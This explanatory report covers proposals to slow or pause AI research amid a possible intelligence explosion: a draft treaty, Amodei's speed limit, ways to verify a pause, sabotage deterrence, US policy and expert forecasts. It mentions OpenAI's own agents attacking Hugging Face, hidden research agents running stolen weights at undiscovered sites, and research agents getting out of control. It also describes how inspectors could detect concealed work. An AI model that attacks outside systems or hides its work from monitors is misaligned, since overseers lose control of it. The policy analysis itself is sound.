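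The usual objection to a halt in one country is that its rivals would continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the US alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint halt by the US and China without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. They therefore insist on a worldwide agreement, and expect that the two countries together could persuade or pressure nearly all the others to join. This is plausible if both governments come to fear advanced AI more than they fear each other, but neither has said anything to suggest it does.

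The treaty's limits on hardware would slowly become ineffective as training needs less compute. At 35 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s would take almost six years to perform 10^24 operations. If efficiency tripled every year for three years, matching the same model would take a twenty-seventh of the computing, which the 16 chips could do in about 11 weeks. Scher and colleagues reply that this is why the treaty must restrict research, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

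Proponents of the research ban argue that it is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them. But a hidden project with a capable model would need far fewer people, and interviews can't reveal what AI agents are doing at an undiscovered site.

Copied weights make such a project easier. By the earlier estimates for a 400-billion-parameter model, 16 H100s could run about 70 research agents. Running them would leave no chips for experiments, so the agents could hardly sustain a takeoff by themselves. They could still work on theory or write better code, and a group with several hidden clusters could do more. Halting research would be much harder after a theft of weights, even if the operators of every large data centre complied.

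Critics also worry about the power a treaty would give governments, which would have to track researchers and monitor computing. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence could gain unrivalled power with little public oversight. Their argument depends on how likely superintelligence is in the near future, since the surveillance would bring little benefit if progress levelled off.

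### Slowing down by agreement

Many people in the AI industry want progress to slow but not stop. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked for the means to slow it. Governments would need those means before they could agree on when to use them.

In September Amodei proposed a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on safety research. His plan had three steps:

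1. Embedded evaluators check each developer's safety practices from inside the company.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Developers can invite evaluators without anyone's permission, as Anthropic did. Agreeing on a pace is legally risky, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei therefore wants government support, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* says includes an antitrust waiver. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) calls the request for a waiver dubious and argues that September's White House accord made it unnecessary. But the accord deals with auditing and internal controls and sets no common pace, so companies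 that agreed on a pace would still need antitrust protection.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei wanted to slow a race that his own company was winning. This is a good reason for a government, rather than the industry, to set any limit, but it isn't a reason to doubt that a limit would help.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a speed limit rather than a halt like MIRI's. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and the benefits of AI are large.

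Such a rule would act directly on the core feedback loop by delaying when each new model starts to help with research. Lifland modelled the effect, generously assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The modelled rule delayed full automation of AI research by about two months in the median case, and delayed AI able to do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

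Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's takeoff model, the shorter wait causes the longer delay. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a takeoff, full automation would come about two weeks later, whereas the six-week pause in pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. The difference makes sense because Anthropic's agents can continue doing research while pre-training is delayed. The model's inputs are very uncertain, so the comparison is more useful than the exact figures.

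Lifland would go much further than Amodei. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. He argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

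China has given little sign of wanting the deal Amodei describes, which would come with tighter controls on its chip supply. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The New Indian Express cites a model of a two-country race in which the country behind keeps racing if the leader pauses. In that model, the danger passes when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect.

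After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Neither commits anyone to slowing down, but a record of honest incident reports would make a later agreement easier to trust.

### How anyone could verify a pause

Anthropic's delay shows how hard it is to check even a short pause. The Tech Trenches newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the new one. The author still believes Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

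Arms control has usually relied on limits that the other side could check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were harder to detect. Amodei has compared his speed limit to the SALT agreements, which capped missiles that satellites could count. The New Indian Express replies that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement this way, since a data centre where a model is training its successor looks from outside like one where a model is answering users' questions.

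Inspectors would therefore need to be inside the data centres, where they could check whether groups of chips were exchanging results in the regular pattern of a large training run. They could also look for hidden research agents by comparing the tokens customers had paid for with the total the chips produced. A large unexplained gap would suggest internal work. The developer could disguise some research as customer traffic, but it would also have to fake the payments.

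A waiting period would be easier to verify than an overall pace. An evaluator with access to a developer's logs could see when a model finished training and which model each research agent was running. The weak point of a waiting period is that it depends on what counts as research. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work, and the company decides what qualifies, but some work, such as a better way to detect errors in training, could improve both safety and capability. Lifland prefers a limit on compute for AI research, which would be harder to evade by relabelling a project but would require someone to measure all the chips.

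Verifying a pause between the US and China would be harder still. Each would expect the other to hide chips, so the draft treaty lets both run their own checks rather than relying on voluntary declarations. Both would also worry about inspectors stealing secrets.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries that can't agree on a pause might threaten each other instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that any state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If those failed, it could attack power plants or bomb the data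 centres. In theory, no state would try to race ahead because it would know that it would fail.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that rivals might not see an advance in time, or might attack on a false alarm. Events in 2026 support him. OpenAI took eight days to notice signs of its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, and outsiders looking at released models missed the faster progress that METR found inside Anthropic. A foreign intelligence service might do better by recruiting staff or breaking into the company's systems, but it could hardly count on recognising a takeoff within weeks.

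Sabotage might also fail to stop the research, because agents at other sites could carry on with their own copies of the weights. Destroying every site would mean a major attack on another country, possibly one with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest keeping data centres away from cities and making the steps of escalation clear, to make an attack less likely to start a war. That would limit deaths, but a government that believed its lead in AI was essential to its survival might retaliate anyway.

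Supporters can reply that some threat of sabotage exists whether or not anyone endorses it. States already spy on one another's technology companies, and a government that feared a rival's superintelligence would consider an attack even without a doctrine. Clear rules might be safer than improvising. This is a reasonable argument for discussing red lines, but it doesn't make sabotage a dependable way to halt research.

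### The US government's refusal to slow AI

The US government has the most power over the leading developers, and it doesn't want them to slow down. Two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation, and that he and his allies dismiss the companies' warnings as exaggerated or self-serving.

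Since October the administration has supervised the companies more closely without changing that position. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, began work in mid-October with a 120-day clock and told developers to report incidents. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the commitments in that report would let the government halt research.

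The November elections may eventually matter more. A bill that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June would pause the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards, but it was still in committee when NDTV reported on the election results. Even if it became law, existing data centres would keep running. One executive told NDTV that capacity already under construction should keep improvements to AI models on track through 2028.

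The June order shows that the administration will stop an AI model when it sees a threat to national security. It might do the same if research agents got out of control, despite its opposition to a general slowdown. But it would be improvising with a power designed for exports and would depend on the developer to identify the machines to stop.

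## What experts expect about takeoff and intervention

Most AI researchers who have answered detailed questions about AI taking over AI research think it could happen, and many consider it dangerous. They disagree about how soon it will happen, how much it would speed up progress, and what governments should do. Governments would have more reason to prepare for a halt if experts agreed on when they might need one.

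### Researchers at companies and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviewers asked what automated research would look like, whether companies would release the systems that did it, and how to reduce the risks.

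Twenty of the 25 experts interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because they thought faster progress would make every other AI risk worse. Seventeen also feared that regulation and human understanding would fall behind. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned limits on data.

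Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvements. The academics were more divided, and several thought automating research would take a conceptual breakthrough. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of the field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. A former company researcher said people inside the labs had seen similar objections turn out to be false before.

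Some of the disagreement may come from where people work. Interviewees said that people who expect rapid progress tend to join AI companies, which need to impress investors. Universities reward criticism, and one PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject there risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But company researchers also see models that outsiders don't, and METR's later work at Anthropic showed how much difference this access can make.

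Of the 20 people with a clear view on deployment, 10 expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, 4 expected a public release, and 6 thought it would depend on the company or the government. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for internal use, 17 of 25. The main arguments for secrecy were that a release would help competitors and that serving customers would use up scarce chips. The main argument against it was that companies need the revenue.

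Field and colleagues also asked about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments when crossed. Interviewees were split on the idea, and even supporters saw problems. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger, while with a vague one, such as a ban on self-improvement, it is hard to measure whether AI has crossed it. One company researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare". Another interviewee said a limit could block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late.

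Almost everyone preferred more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much research AI is doing. That is a sensible first step for people who are unsure what will happen, but a report doesn't give a government the power to act on what it learns.

### Why the same evidence doesn't settle the argument

The Georgetown workshop of July 2025 included people from both sides, among them Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, and Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI will behave like a normal technology and later helped run the NeurIPS test with Kirgis. Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation proceeds.

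People who expected rapid progress tended to think of AI research as a body of work, with AI doing a growing share of it. They expected a productivity gain of 20 per cent to become tenfold and later a hundredfold, with each gain helping to remove the next obstacle. People who expected a plateau thought that the first tasks to be automated were unusually easy to describe and score, so finishing them would only bring researchers sooner to the tasks that AI can't do. The rise in Anthropic's automation index from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent fits both accounts.

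The workshop participants agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one. They generally supported more transparency but did not agree on whether the law should require it. Some participants with government experience said that companies already shared information informally. According to the workshop report, strict legal duties could make companies more guarded.

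### The case for preparing now

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) argues that governments should treat the possibility of such an explosion as urgent. It defines an explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI.

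Four of them work for companies that develop AI: Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, and Jack Clark and the economist Anton Korinek at Anthropic. Korinek is also a professor at the University of Virginia. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who wrote Forethought's best-known argument for a software intelligence explosion, are also authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on Forethought's work.

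The paper gives no estimate of how likely an explosion is. According to the paper, productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed to trigger one but are probably getting close. It cites "some tentative extrapolations" in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, and describes full automation within the next few years as a serious possibility.

The 2028 date comes from METR's time horizons. If the best model could do 16-hour tasks in spring 2026, a three-month project of about 500 hours was five doublings away. That would take 15 months if horizons doubled every three months, 20 months if they doubled every four, and 35 months at the older rate of every seven. Mid-2028 therefore allows for some slowing of the recent trend, but not a return to the older one. The date also depends on success on half of a set of well-specified software tasks carrying over to research,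 which is messier.

Chan and colleagues then estimate how fast progress could become after full automation. They use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates that r, the returns to research, is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. At the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

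The calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data. In two of the three areas, the uncertainty range for r also extends well below 1, and progress would slow down if r were below 1. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and find mixed evidence on whether compute would hold research back.

They also estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI could generate by the number an AI system might need to do a researcher's daily work, which they put at 5 million at most. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models. It also assumes that OpenAI would use all of that capacity for research, and it would have far fewer AI researchers if it also had to serve customers.

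If AI progress were ten times faster than today, a law that takes a year to pass would arrive after ten years' worth of progress at the current pace. Time would be shortest where defences depend on the physical world. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. In computer security, defenders might keep up because AI would help both sides.

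Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare before an explosion begins. They propose standard reports on research automation from the leading developers, and suggest that governments consider requiring independent checks before a company uses a new model internally. They also want governments to develop ways to slow the research, such as limits on how fast capabilities can increase and procedures for pausing particular workloads in data centres. To reduce the risk of conflict, countries could share incident reports and run war games. Finally, they propose preparing for an explosion's effects with emergency response plans, safeguards on governments' own use of AI and better defences against misuse.

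The paper doesn't call for a pause. It warns that a government could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favoured.

### Forecasts with dates

Clark (2026) is more specific than the paper he co-wrote. His May essay, *Automating AI Research*, gives a roughly 60 per cent chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor, with no human involvement, by the end of 2028, and a 30 per cent chance for 2027.

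He argues that most AI research is unglamorous engineering and that AI can already do much of it. He doesn't expect the milestone sooner mainly because AI hasn't yet shown much of the creativity that some research requires. His evidence from the coding test SWE-Bench is weaker than it looks. He calls the test a reliable proxy for programming ability, but OpenAI had announced in February that leading models had seen some of its problems in training, as The Decoder reported.

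The AI Futures Project forecasts when a company will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the median forecast of its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland's median forecast moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier.

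The August update includes a simple calculation whose result depends heavily on a few guesses. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain (the speed-up minus 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the milestone around May 2028. If programmers are only 1.4 times as fast today, the date moves to the end of 2028. If instead the gain takes ten months to double, the date moves to early 2030. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate their own speed.

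The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports later dates from a broader panel, for a broader event. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and covered AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record in forecasting, mostly of geopolitical events. The event was the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

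The experts' median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, their median estimate for the year was 2050. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Date made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | A leading model can train its successor without people | 30% for 2027; about 60% by end of 2028 | May 2026 |
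| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 | April 2026 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030; 80% by January 2035 | August 2026 |
| Panel superforecasters | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | Median 2028 | April–May 2026 |
| Panel experts | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | Median 2030 | April–May 2026 |
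| Panel superforecasters | AGI, if before 2100 | Median 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| Panel experts | AGI, if before 2100 | Median 2050 | April–May 2026 |

The 2028 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different events. An AI system could run all of a company's research and still be worse at law than a good lawyer, so someone could accept both Clark's forecast and the panel's.

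### Reasons to expect slower progress

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has long argued that systems trained mainly on text don't learn how the physical world works. If he is right, research agents built on language models might keep making those models more efficient without ever reaching superintelligence. But the agents could also help people find a better approach, so his view doesn't rule out a later takeoff.

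In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. He has long argued that neural networks become unreliable in situations unlike their training data, which matters for research because it is supposed to produce something new. A run of successful AI-designed research programmes would answer his objection, but high scores on familiar kinds of task don't.

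Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work. He thinks the computing power behind recent gains is becoming too expensive to keep increasing at the same rate. That would slow progress from bigger training runs, but not necessarily a feedback loop that runs on better software, unless experiments also need ever more chips.

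Some people inside the companies also expect a gradual change. One researcher told Field and colleagues that automation would be like an increase in the supply of labour, and that there would be no single day when somebody tried self-improvement and it worked. Gradual change could still be fast, but governments would have a better chance of noticing it.

### How much weight the forecasts deserve

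None of these groups is a representative sample of experts. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited. They found ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts, and most of the rest through papers and workshops on related subjects, so people who had never taken the idea seriously were unlikely to be included. A single author did the main analysis of the transcripts, using Claude to help sort people's positions. The interviews are good evidence of the reasons researchers give, but not of how common each view is.

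Definitions vary between studies and even within a single one. Field and colleagues asked about AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models, which the coding agents of 2026 already do. They told participants that an intelligence explosion meant exponential growth, which describes much of AI's progress so far, whereas Chan and colleagues mean a sharp departure from that trend. Clark first describes a system that could plausibly build its own successor, and later one that can train its successor, which is easier.

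The panel's AGI question has a similar problem. Its main text requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote requires it to beat the best human performance. The question also asks what other panellists will believe, and questions of this type are easy to misread. The institute had to revise its first report because of an error involving another such question, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement.

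Forecasts have been both too high and too low. In April and May 2026, the panel's experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Eighteen days later, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, already close to the experts' year-end forecast.

The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake and expected progress to be faster than it was. By its own assessment in August 2026, AI was progressing at about 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in AI 2027, though the figure depends on which measures are included. The project was roughly right about the automation of coding but wrong to expect China to have merged its AI projects by mid-2026. If progress continued at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in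 early 2028, so even a sizeable error in the pace changes the date by less than a year.

These dates also assume that nobody slows AI down. Since August, the group has explicitly forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Its dates are useful for judging how much time governments might have to act, but they don't account for the effects of any government action.

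### Evidence that could change minds

The two sides agree on some of what to measure, though not on a result that would settle the argument. Participants at the Georgetown workshop prioritised measuring how well AI handles long tasks, handles messy tasks with no clear measure of success, and learns new skills on the job. From inside companies, they most wanted to know how large the tasks given to AI were and how quickly training methods were improving. If human researchers kept having to take on new kinds of work that AI couldn't do, that would be evidence that people will continue to have a role.

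*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists specific results that would make such a takeoff seem more likely. It is one person's list, but each item tests an assumption the two sides disagree about.

The clearest test would come if the supply of chips stopped growing quickly. If AI progress kept accelerating anyway, research labour would probably be responsible. If progress slowed in line with the chip supply, the case for a software explosion would be much weaker. The slowdown that Ord expects could provide this test. METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace does not provide it, because the company was still adding chips for experiments.

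A good randomised trial of extra research labour would also be strong evidence. So would major advances from universities or Chinese developers with few chips, because they would show that useful experiments can be small. According to the post, though, such advances could mislead if the leading companies had already made the same discoveries in secret. The post gives less weight to large gains in coding speed, because judgement about what to research is likely to be the main limit once AI does all the work.

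Some people have said what would change their minds. Clark wrote that if AI can't train its successor by the end of 2028, the current approach probably has a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix. The PhD student who doubted AI's creativity said a concrete milestone would be an AI system proposing a new training method and showing that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. Another sceptical researcher would take an explosion more seriously if AI became better at judging research ideas in fields it hadn't trained on.

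A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that such tests might miss the most important change, because a takeoff might begin only when AI gains some ability that people can't expand, such as learning from far fewer experiments. In that case, the record of human research would be a poor guide, and each generation of AI that failed to cause a takeoff would show only that its own abilities weren't enough. The author replied that the first AIs to do research will probably work much like human researchers, so their results should still be informative.

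The author expected some evidence within a year and "reasonably decisive evidence by 2030". If Kokotajlo and Clark are right about 2028, a government that waited for the decisive evidence could act two years too late.
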